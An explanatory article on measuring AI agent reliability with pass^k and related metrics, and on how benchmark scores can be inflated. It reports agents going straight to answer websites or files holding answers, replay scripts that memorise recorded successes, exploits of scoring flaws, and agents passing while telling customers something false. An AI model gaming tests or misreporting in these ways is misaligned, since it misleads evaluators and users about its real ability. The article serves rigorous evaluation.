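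The difference in test-set size matters a lot. With 10,000 images and a true accuracy of 80%, the best of 1,000 equally good and independent models would score about 1.3 points above its true accuracy. With 50 tasks and a success rate of 0.9, the best of 1,000 such agents would score about 23 points above its true pass^8. Real versions of a model are far from independent, so both figures are overestimates, but the possible error is still much larger for pass^8.

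A stable ranking is also less reassuring to someone who needs a system to meet a fixed standard. The best CIFAR-10 model kept its first place on the new images, but its error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%. The chance that it would classify eight random images correctly in a row fell from about 88% to 69%.

### Replaying a recorded success

An agent can also score well because it has memorised how to complete the tasks. D'Oro and colleagues at Meta built an extreme example. They recorded the clicks and keystrokes from a leading model's successful attempts, then wrote a script of about one megabyte that replayed them without taking any input from the screen. The table shows the success rates of the script and the model it copied.

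| Benchmark | Original model | Replay script |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (desktop tasks) | 70.6% | 71.1% |
| MobileWorld (phone tasks) | 32.7% | 41.5% |
| DigiWorld (phone tasks with varied starting states) | 45.7% | 6.9% |

OSWorld and MobileWorld start each task from the same state every time, so a script's recorded clicks still land in the right places. The MobileWorld result covers 96 of its 201 tasks, because the others would not run reliably. On DigiWorld, which varies the data, visual theme and starting screen, the script succeeded only on simple tasks such as logging out, where the right button is always in the same place.

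They also proved that such a script's expected success rate equals the original agent's pass@k if the environment always starts from the same state and responds to the same actions in the same way. Suppose the original agent attempts each task k times, and the script stores one successful attempt at each task if there was one. A stored success will always work again in such an environment, so the script solves a task if at least one of the k attempts succeeded. For a task with success rate p, the probability of this is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and averaging over tasks gives the agent's pass@k.

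Pass^k does not protect against this, because a stored success works on every trial. The script's pass^8 is the same as its pass^1, and both equal the original agent's pass@k on average. Agent A from the first section has a 0.6 chance of solving each task and a pass^8 of 0.017. A script that stored its successes from eight attempts per task would have a pass^8 above 0.999. Memorisation would also raise pass^1 to that level, but from 0.60, which is a much smaller gain. The script would not change the scores of agent B, which always solves the same 60 tasks.

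Real environments rarely repeat perfectly. If technical faults caused 1% of replays to fail, a script with a recording for every task would have a pass^8 of about 0.92, which is still higher than any agent pass^8 reported above.

A model may have seen solutions to a benchmark's tasks during training, and memorising them would help it in the same way as a script that blindly replays them. Exact replay is harder when a simulated customer words requests differently each time. But each τ-bench task has the same customer details and correct final database in every trial, so an agent that had memorised the outcomes could still recognise the customer and make the right change.

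### Scores that reward consistent failure

Some reliability metrics can improve when an agent gets worse. Rabanser and colleagues wanted to measure consistency separately from ability, so their score treats an agent that always fails a task as being just as consistent as one that always solves it. The formula is

outcome consistency = mean over tasks of (2p − 1)²,

where p is the share of trials of a task that succeed. The table compares what a single task adds to this score and to pass^8.

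| Success rate on the task | Outcome consistency | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.16 | below 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.004 |
| 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

An agent that never solves anything has perfect outcome consistency. A developer could therefore raise this score by making an agent give up on every task it solves less than half the time, much as a bank under a VaR limit could improve its reported risk by taking on worse losses further out in the tail. Giving up can never raise pass^8, because p^8 always increases with p, the agent's success rate on a task, but it lowers the score very little on tasks the agent usually fails. An agent that stopped attempting a task it solves 30% of the time would lose less than 0.001 of a possible 1 point on that task.

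The number of runs also affects the outcome consistency score. If the true success rate is 0.5, the score should be 0, but it averages 0.2 with five runs and 0.5 with two, because a few runs often all succeed or all fail by chance. Using fewer runs therefore tends to make agents look more consistent. Rabanser and colleagues ran every task five times, so this doesn't distort comparisons between their models much, but it would matter if developers chose their own number of runs.

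Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, and suggested that larger models have more ways to approach a task. Another possible explanation is that smaller models fail more tasks every time, which the formula counts as perfect consistency. When they dropped 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in them, accuracy rose considerably, but consistency did not reliably improve. The formula may explain this too, because a capable agent fails a task with a wrong answer key every time and so scores as perfectly consistent on it.

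Their robustness scores have a similar weakness. Each score is an agent's accuracy under difficult conditions, such as reworded instructions, divided by its accuracy under normal ones, and capped at 1. An agent that scores 60% normally and 50% with reworded instructions gets 0.83. If its normal accuracy fell to 50% and its accuracy with reworded instructions stayed the same, its robustness score would rise to 1.

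Rabanser and colleagues intended these scores to accompany accuracy, and anyone who reads both would notice such a decline. The problem arises if a leaderboard ranks agents by the reliability score alone.

### Credit for doing nothing

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) audited ten popular agent benchmarks. In seven of them, an agent could succeed without the intended ability or fail despite having it. Seven also had scoring that could be wrong about whether the agent had succeeded, and all ten had gaps in how they reported results.

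τ-bench includes requests that the agent should refuse, such as changing a ticket that doesn't allow changes. The correct final database for these tasks is an unchanged one, so an agent that does nothing at all passes. Such tasks make up 38% of the airline set and 6% of the shop set. An agent that returned only empty replies therefore scored 38% at the airline, more than the 35% that Zhu and colleagues give for an agent based on GPT-4o.

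Pass^k can widen the empty agent's lead over the GPT-4o agent. The empty agent does the same thing in every trial, so its pass^8 is also 38%. The GPT-4o agent's pass^8 can't be higher than 35%, and it will be lower if the agent solves any task only some of the time. Removing the refusal tasks would let an agent grant every request without penalty, so a better fix would be to check that the agent also looked up the booking and told the customer the right reason.

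Flaws can also lower scores. Zhu and colleagues found that changes to real websites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome part of OSWorld, lowering one agent's score on that part by 28 points. Agents usually fail a broken task every time, so more trials would make the wrong score look more certain.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, used an automated system to audit ten agent benchmarks and got near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving a single task. On four benchmarks without fundamental design problems, repairs reduced the share of tasks open to such shortcuts from nearly all to under 10%. A shortcut that works once will usually work in all eight trials that pass^8 requires, while an agent that attempts the task as intended may fail one of them. Ranking by pass^8 instead of pass^1 can therefore widen the lead of an agent that exploits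 a scoring flaw over agents that don't.

### Hidden test sets

Keeping the tasks secret prevents developers from memorising them or testing hundreds of versions on them. For example, *τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Sierra and Princeton University, requires an AI system to build a customer-service agent from a fictional company's records. The organisers then score the agent on simulated customers that the AI system has not seen.

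Keeping test tasks secret can also encourage developers to make their systems more broadly capable. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models this as a game between an evaluator and a developer. If the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tasks, the developer has no reason to improve at anything else. But the developer's best strategy when tasks are picked at random from a hidden collection is to prepare for every task that might come up, in proportion to how likely each one seems.

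The advantage fades as the developer sees more tasks. In one version of the model, the upper limit on the harm from this specialisation grows in proportion to s/(s + N), where s is the number of tasks shown so far and N is the number of possible tasks. With 1,000 possible tasks and 20 shown each week, the limit would reach about half its maximum after a year. Showing fewer tasks slows this growth but makes each score noisier. Repeated trials help because they reduce execution noise without revealing more tasks. Truong and colleagues conclude that the evaluator must keep adding new kinds of task, since fresh examples of the same kinds would still let the developer specialise.

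Benchmark organisers also struggle to hide a test from the company whose model is taking it. Most leading models run on their developers' own computers, so the organisers have to send the tasks there. Singh and colleagues point out that a company that hosts its own model can collect every question the model receives on Chatbot Arena. A contract could forbid the company to keep or train on this data, but outsiders would struggle to check whether it complied.

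### Regenerated tasks

An organiser can rely less on secrecy by generating new tasks for each round. Rabanser and colleagues recommend benchmarks that can vary their tasks and environments over ones with a fixed test set. DigiWorld can produce over 3.2 million combinations of task and starting state. A program checks that each one is possible, makes sense and isn't already complete at the start.

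Starting every trial from a different state also changes what pass^k measures, because the agent has to succeed on k versions of a task instead of on one version k times. This is closer to what a company with many customers needs, but the scores will usually be lower and can't be compared with scores from identical trials. In D'Oro and colleagues' tests, changing only one feature, such as the visual theme, shifted success rates by an average of 9 to 21 points, depending on the feature and the model.

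New tasks also make comparisons over time less precise unless the organiser reruns the older agents. Rerunning them can be cheap for simple tasks. At 15 cents per conversation, eight trials of each of 114 new phone company tasks from τ²-Bench would cost about $140 per agent. A developer could still train an agent on the program that generates the tasks. The agent would then really get better at fixing the phone faults in those tasks, but not necessarily at handling other customer requests.

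### Published trajectories

A trajectory is the full record of what an agent did in a trial. Sierra's *𝜏-Bench leaderboard* marks submissions as verified if they include all their trajectories and pass an independent check. Readers can then see whether an agent that passed a refusal task looked up the booking. They can also count the successes on each task to recalculate pass^k and test whether a lead is significant.

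Trajectories can't show how many other versions the developer tried first. Sierra's announcement doesn't mention a hidden test set or a limit on submissions. If the tasks are fixed, publishing successful trajectories also lets anyone write a script that replays them or train a model to repeat the same steps. An organiser could avoid this by publishing the trajectories only after replacing the tasks.

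### Limits on submissions and a second test

Singh and colleagues propose that Chatbot Arena publish every score, including those of private versions, and limit each company to perhaps three versions at a time. In the example with 50 tasks, the best of three versions would score about 6 points too high on pass^8, compared with 11 for the best of ten. The limit would have to cover the whole competition, because a company that tested three versions every month would test 36 in a year. Such limits achieve very little if the tasks are public, because developers can choose the best version before submitting.

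A second test removes the selection effect more directly. The organiser can let developers choose their best version by any method, then run that version again on new tasks and publish only the second score. Kaggle's private test sets play this role in prediction contests. The second score is as noisy as the first, but luck in the first test no longer raises it. The new tasks also expose agents that memorised the original ones, though an agent that exploits a scoring flaw will pass again if the new tasks have the same flaw. To save money, an organiser could retest only the agents whose first scores would put them in the top few places.

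## Whether higher reliability scores mean more reliable systems

Retesting an agent and trying it on new tasks can show that a high score wasn't due to luck or memorisation. The agent may still be unreliable in real use, because customers behave differently from simulated ones and serious failures may be too rare to appear in a benchmark.

### Fifteen agents over two years

Rabanser and colleagues asked whether agents had become more reliable as they became more accurate. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The benchmarks were the 26 airline tasks in τ-bench that have no known errors and GAIA, which tests general assistants on 165 tasks that involve finding answers by browsing the web and working with files. Each agent attempted every task five times, with further runs under changed conditions.

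They computed twelve metrics in four groups. The ranges in the table come from Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, where the team publishes its results.

| Group | What the metrics measure | Range across the 15 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, follow similar steps and cost about the same | 0.69 to 0.84 |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results | 0.43 to 0.84 |
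| Robustness | How much accuracy remains after rewording, technical faults or changes of data format | 0.84 to 0.99 |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how badly | 0.77 to 1.00 |

The overall reliability score is the average of the first three groups. Rabanser and colleagues found that it improved only slightly over 24 months, while accuracy rose steadily. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and close to zero on GAIA. Newer models' stated confidence matched their actual accuracy noticeably better. On GAIA, however, it was no better at separating right answers from wrong ones, and for some of the latest models it was worse.

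The improvement in reliability looks small partly because of the scale. On the tracker, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. Reliability has less room to vary, because even the least accurate agent scored 0.92 for robustness and 0.72 for consistency. The least reliable agent is 0.31 short of a perfect score and the most reliable is 0.13 short, which is less than half as far.

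Overall reliability also tracks accuracy closely, with a correlation of 0.92 across the 15 agents. Part of this correlation comes from the formula for predictability, which is one minus the average squared difference between the agent's confidence and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure). An agent that always reports complete confidence in success therefore gets a predictability score equal to its accuracy. The correlation with accuracy is 0.93 for predictability but only 0.54 for consistency, so the evidence that reliability lags behind accuracy is strongest for consistency. However, the least accurate agent has a higher outcome consistency (0.80) than all but the four most accurate agents, because an agent that fails every time gets a full consistency score.

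The team has also corrected several mistakes. In the original GAIA setup, agents could open a file that contained the correct answer, and some went straight to websites that host the answers. Such leaks can make an agent look accurate and consistent. A missing software package made agents fail every task that involved an Excel file. Four readers independently noticed that the outcome consistency formula wrongly gave a score of zero to any task with mixed results. The overall trend remained after these corrections, and on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

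In late November 2026, the tracker still listed those two models and Gemini 3.5 Flash among its newest. It did not include Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra, so it can't show whether the trend has continued.

### A separate score for safety

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall average because rare catastrophes would hardly affect it. They calculate safety as

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations),

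where a language model judges each violation and rates its severity as 0.25, 0.5 or 1. Suppose an agent commits a violation of the highest severity in 1% of tasks. Its safety score would be 0.99. If safety were a fourth equal part of the overall score, these violations would lower that score by only 0.0025. Rabanser and colleagues instead treat any decline in safety as a hard constraint, which good results elsewhere can't offset.

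But the safety score is itself an average. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks gets the same 0.99 as one that does serious damage in 1%, although most companies would much prefer the first. The tracker helps by giving the frequency and average severity separately, but a company that mainly fears high-severity violations would find the rate of those more useful. In τ-bench, high-severity violations were rare, and the most common violations were financial mistakes, such as incorrect charges and refunds.

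### Does reliability follow from capability?

Until agents are close to perfect, two with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways, which is a reason to measure reliability separately. One objection is that sufficiently capable agents will be reliable anyway, because an agent that succeeds at everything is also perfectly consistent and can correctly report full confidence every time. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for perfect accuracy but point out that current agents are far from it on realistic tasks. They also expect researchers to keep creating harder benchmarks as models improve.

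Pass^k adds less information as the average success rate approaches 100%. At an average of 90%, pass^8 can be anywhere from 43% to 90%, so it adds a lot of information. At 99.4%, pass^8 must be at least 95%, so a buyer who knows the average learns little more from pass^8.

The objection therefore has some force for a company with one fixed job. Harder benchmarks don't make that job harder, and agents may eventually do it almost perfectly. The company would still need to know how much harm the remaining failures do. An agent that handles 10,000 requests a day with a 99.4% success rate fails 60 times, and neither its average nor its pass^8 measures the harm from those failures.

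Rabanser and colleagues used only one scaffold per benchmark, and a different one could have changed the results. They set the temperature to zero wherever a model allowed it, which may make agents look more consistent than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy. The τ-bench results rest on only 26 tasks, so the standard error of a 70% accuracy score, as an estimate for similar tasks, could be as high as 9 points. Small changes from one model to the next may therefore be noise, which makes the two-year trend more trustworthy than any single comparison.

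### Clearer instructions and reused plans

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tried to find out what makes agents unreliable by changing one thing at a time on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks. In ten attempts at each task, an agent based on GPT-5 solved about 78% of the tasks at least once but only about 36% every time.

Removing randomness did not reliably raise pass^3. An agent that always makes the same choice will fail every time if that choice is bad. As described above, a temperature of zero raised pass^3 for two models and lowered it for a third. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also had each agent write a plan once and follow it in every run. This brought the third model's pass^3 back to about where it had started (21.9%, compared with 22.2%). One of the other two models kept its gain, but the other lost most of its own.

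Clearer instructions helped more. The original instructions often allowed several interpretations, but the grading program accepted only one. The table gives pass^1 followed by pass^3, in percent. In the last two rows, the agent could retry a failed task up to five times, and the whole sequence counted as one run.

| Setting | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 57.6, 45.4 | 70.2, 61.2 | 50.8, 35.7 |
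| Clearer instructions | 68.1, 57.6 | 73.1, 67.3 | 55.5, 38.2 |
| Retries without an explanation | 64.5, 55.7 | 73.2, 66.8 | 62.3, 49.6 |
| Retries with specific feedback | 73.0, 63.2 | 77.4, 70.6 | 72.7, 63.4 |

With clearer instructions, GPT-5 succeeded more often and was also more consistent for its level of success. The ratio of its pass^3 to its pass^1 rose from 79% to 85%. Kimi 2.5's pass^3 also rose, but its ratio fell slightly.

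The researchers used the grading program to write the clearer instructions, so some of the gain may come from telling the agent what the grader would check. The gain still has value, because real users usually know which result they want, even if they forget to say so, and an agent could get the same information by asking. The retries depend on a correct judgement that the first attempt failed, which is harder to obtain because many failures in business software look like successes until somebody checks the records.

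Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also let agents learn from earlier attempts. Starting from the clearer instructions, they ran each task several times, compared the successes with the failures, and wrote a plan for the next runs. Over two rounds, GPT-5's pass^3 rose from 57.6% to 65.1% and Kimi 2.5's from 38.2% to 42.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 67.3% to 63.2% after the first round, then recovered to 66.2%.

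These plans came from attempts at the same tasks the researchers later used for testing, and the method relied on correct verdicts about which attempts had succeeded. A company that repeats the same jobs every day could benefit in the same way. On a public leaderboard, the method would raise pass^k partly by preparing the agent for those tasks, as the replay script did more extremely. A test on new tasks would show whether the agent had learned anything more general.

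### Fine-tuning on ThinkingBox

Training is a more direct way to raise a score. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B with reinforcement learning on 187 tasks, none of which appear in the 507-task ThinkingBox test set. The reward was 1 if an attempt passed every check and 0 otherwise. They used GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same task and makes the better ones more likely. If all eight attempts in a group succeed or all eight fail, there is nothing to compare, so they replaced those groups.

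Pass^1 on the test set rose from 51.7% to 60.8%, putting the model ahead of GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3. Milletarì and Kundu found gains in all five kinds of business, from the 3.9 points in the shop mentioned above to 14.5 at the bank. Pass@20 hardly changed, and the difference in pass@5 was not statistically significant. The training therefore seems to have made the model better at tasks it could already solve sometimes, without enabling it to solve many new ones.

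Pass^5 and pass^20 both rose, which fits this explanation, but these gains are weaker evidence than the gain in pass^1 because Milletarì and Kundu present them only as higher point estimates. The improvement was also uneven. The fine-tuned model succeeded more often than the original on 291 tasks, less often on 126 and equally often on 90. With 20 attempts per task, some of these changes are due to chance, but a company would want to know whether its most common request is among those that got worse.

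The choice of training tasks may have limited the gain in pass^20. Li and colleagues left out tasks that the original model probably solved at least 90% of the time, because there was little left to learn from them. But a small improvement on these tasks adds the most to pass^20. A developer who wanted the highest pass^20 would probably keep them and run them many more times to find the occasional failures.

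Nobody has shown that the improvement carries over to other benchmarks. The training and test sets have different tasks but use the same environment and grading style. Li and colleagues ran one outside benchmark, HumanEval+, a set of 164 short Python programming tasks, but their results for it don't include the fine-tuned models.

Like the audit scores, those results suggest that reliability in one kind of work is a poor guide to reliability in another. The eight models tested on both benchmarks had average success rates within 4.5 points of one another on HumanEval+, but 47 points separated the highest and lowest on ThinkingBox. OpenAI's o3-pro succeeded in 91% of attempts at the HumanEval+ programming tasks and 19% at the ThinkingBox business tasks. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.50, but this figure is very uncertain because there were only eight models and their HumanEval+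 scores were so close.

### Simulated customers and real people

Most of the agent scores above come from conversations with a simulated customer. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced the simulated customer with 451 people across all 165 τ-bench tasks. Three people attempted each task, all with the same GPT-5.2-based agent. The researchers then repeated the tasks with 31 language models as the customer.

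The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose language models that simulated customers, reaching 77.8% with one of them. That top figure probably overstates the true gap for that simulator because it is the highest of many noisy results. The higher rates with most of the other models are better evidence that simulated customers are easier to serve than people.

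This may be because simulated customers tended to give all their details at once, stay polite and cooperate when the agent made mistakes. Short messages made up 29% of people's turns but 1% of GPT-4o's, and people were polite in 15% of turns, compared with 49% for GPT-4o. The agent succeeded less often with four models trained to imitate people or play roles than it did with real people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty in following complex instructions, so a simulated customer that lowers the agent's success rate isn't necessarily more realistic.

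A gap of this size could matter much more for pass^k. If every task had the same success rate, pass^8 would be about 13% with the easiest simulated customer and 3% with people. If the agent always solved some tasks and never the others, the figures would be 78% and 64%. Three conversations per task would be enough to estimate pass^3 with people, but the main comparison uses average success rates. The study relied mainly on one agent, so it doesn't show whether testing with simulated customers would rank agents incorrectly.

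People and the grading program also disagreed about which conversations had succeeded. People judged that 70.6% of the conversations the program failed were successful, and that 33% of those it passed were unsuccessful or only partly successful. By these figures, a pass from the program was almost useless for predicting whether the customer would be satisfied.

Either judgement can be wrong. A customer can't see the shop's database and may leave happy before discovering that the refund went to the wrong card. The program can reject a reasonable solution because it differs from the expected one, and some τ-bench tasks have wrong reference answers. The participants were also paid to play a role, and someone who has really lost money may be less patient or check the outcome more carefully.

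The simulated customer's mistakes can also depend on the agent. In ThinkingBox, Li and colleagues had two language models check 19,390 of the customer's messages for unsupported or contradictory claims. The models flagged 6.3% of the messages, but human reviewers agreed with only about half of the flags they sampled, so the true rate may be nearer 3%. The flagged share ranged from 0.4% with one agent to 23.9% with another. Human reviewers didn't check the rates for individual agents, but a difference that large could favour some agents over others, and running more trials wouldn't remove that bias.

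ThinkingBox's customer is also designed to cooperate. It never changes its mind or deliberately gives a wrong detail, and it sends at most ten messages after the first. In 477 of the 507 tasks, the grading program checks only the database, so an agent could make the right change, tell the customer something false and still pass. A high pass^20 on these tasks shows that the agent repeatedly makes the right changes for patient customers with accurate information.

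### Reworded requests and technical faults

Repeating a task under the same conditions also misses failures that appear when the conditions change. Rabanser and colleagues used GPT-4o to paraphrase each instruction five times. In separate runs, they caused faults, such as failed logins and tool errors, with 20% probability, or changed the names and formats of data the agent received.

Most agents lost little or no accuracy because of the faults, and eight of the 15 on the tracker had no measurable loss. Rewording the instructions had a larger effect, with scores from 0.76 to 0.96, where 1 means no loss. The agent with the highest overall reliability scored 0.84 on rewording. Its average accuracy was 75%, so that score would mean about 63% with reworded instructions. A company that tested it only with the original wording would overestimate its accuracy for customers who phrase things differently.

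An organiser could include these changes in pass^k by wording the task differently in each trial and causing faults in some trials. The score would then depend on how often the organiser introduced each difficulty. If tools fail in 1% of real requests, a test with a 20% fault rate is useful for finding weaknesses but would give a misleading estimate of how often the agent fails in real use.

### How many trials can rule out a rare failure?

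Even a perfectly realistic test needs many trials to detect rare failures. If an agent fails with probability f on each independent trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − f)^n. To rule out a failure rate of f or more with 95% confidence, a tester needs enough failure-free trials to bring this chance down to 5%, which is about 3/f trials when f is small. The table uses the price of a τ²-bench conversation with GPT-4.1, about 15 cents.

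| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free trials needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | $45 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | $450 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | $4,500 |
| 1 in 1 million | about 3 million | $450,000 |

If one trial fails, showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 4,700 trials instead of 2,995. A good agent can also fail the 2,995-trial test by bad luck. With a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000, ten times better than required, it still has a 26% chance of at least one failure.

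Rabanser and colleagues ran the 26 τ-bench tasks five times each under normal conditions, for a total of 130 runs per agent. If an agent committed no severe violations in 130 independent runs, its true rate could still be as high as 2.3%. Their study can therefore show that severe violations are uncommon, but not that they are rare enough for a company that handles thousands of requests a day.

The trials also have to resemble the requests the agent will get in use. Suppose an agent always fails on 1% of customer requests and always succeeds on the rest. If a tester picks 50 requests at random and runs each one 60 times, there is a 60% chance that none of the 50 are requests the agent fails on. All 3,000 trials would then succeed, which would seem to rule out a failure rate above 0.1%, even though the true rate is 1%. With 3,000 different requests, the chance of missing the problem would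 be practically zero.

Some industries require far lower failure rates. Rabanser and colleagues cite a US aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Demonstrating this by testing alone would take about three billion hours without a catastrophe, or 342 years with 1,000 aircraft flying day and night. Nobody could do this before a new aircraft entered service, so regulators must also rely on other evidence, such as analysis of how parts can fail.

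A good record in use has the same limitation. If all failure rates seem equally plausible at the start, an agent that has handled 3,000 requests without a failure has only about a 50% chance of handling the next 3,000 without one. The same holds if both 3,000s are replaced by any other large number. A tester who already had good reason to expect a low failure rate could be more optimistic, but only because of that earlier evidence.

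### Extrapolating from smaller mistakes

Testers can sometimes learn about rare failures from more common, less serious ones. Suppose an agent issues refunds, and a tester records the size of every overpayment. Over many trials, 1% of refunds are more than $100 too high and 0.1% are more than $200 too high. The tester wants to know how often the agent will overpay by more than $400 or $800, which hasn't happened yet.

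The answer depends on how quickly larger overpayments become rarer. If the probability falls tenfold with every extra $100, an overpayment of more than $400 has a probability of 1 in 100,000. If it falls tenfold with every doubling of the amount, the probability is 1 in 10,000. Both rules fit the two observed figures exactly, but for overpayments of more than $800, the first gives a probability of 1 in a billion and the second gives 1 in 100,000.

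More trials would help the tester choose between the rules, especially near the largest overpayments seen so far. In 3,000 trials, only about three refunds would be more than $200 too high, so even the starting figures would be very uncertain. The tester must also assume that future requests will be like those in the test. If a new product costs ten times as much as the old ones, the size of the mistakes may change immediately.

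Extrapolation also works only if the serious failures have the same cause as the smaller ones. Arithmetic errors of $100 and $200 may help predict arithmetic errors of $400, but they can't help predict how often the agent will delete a customer's account, because deleting an account isn't a larger version of the same mistake.
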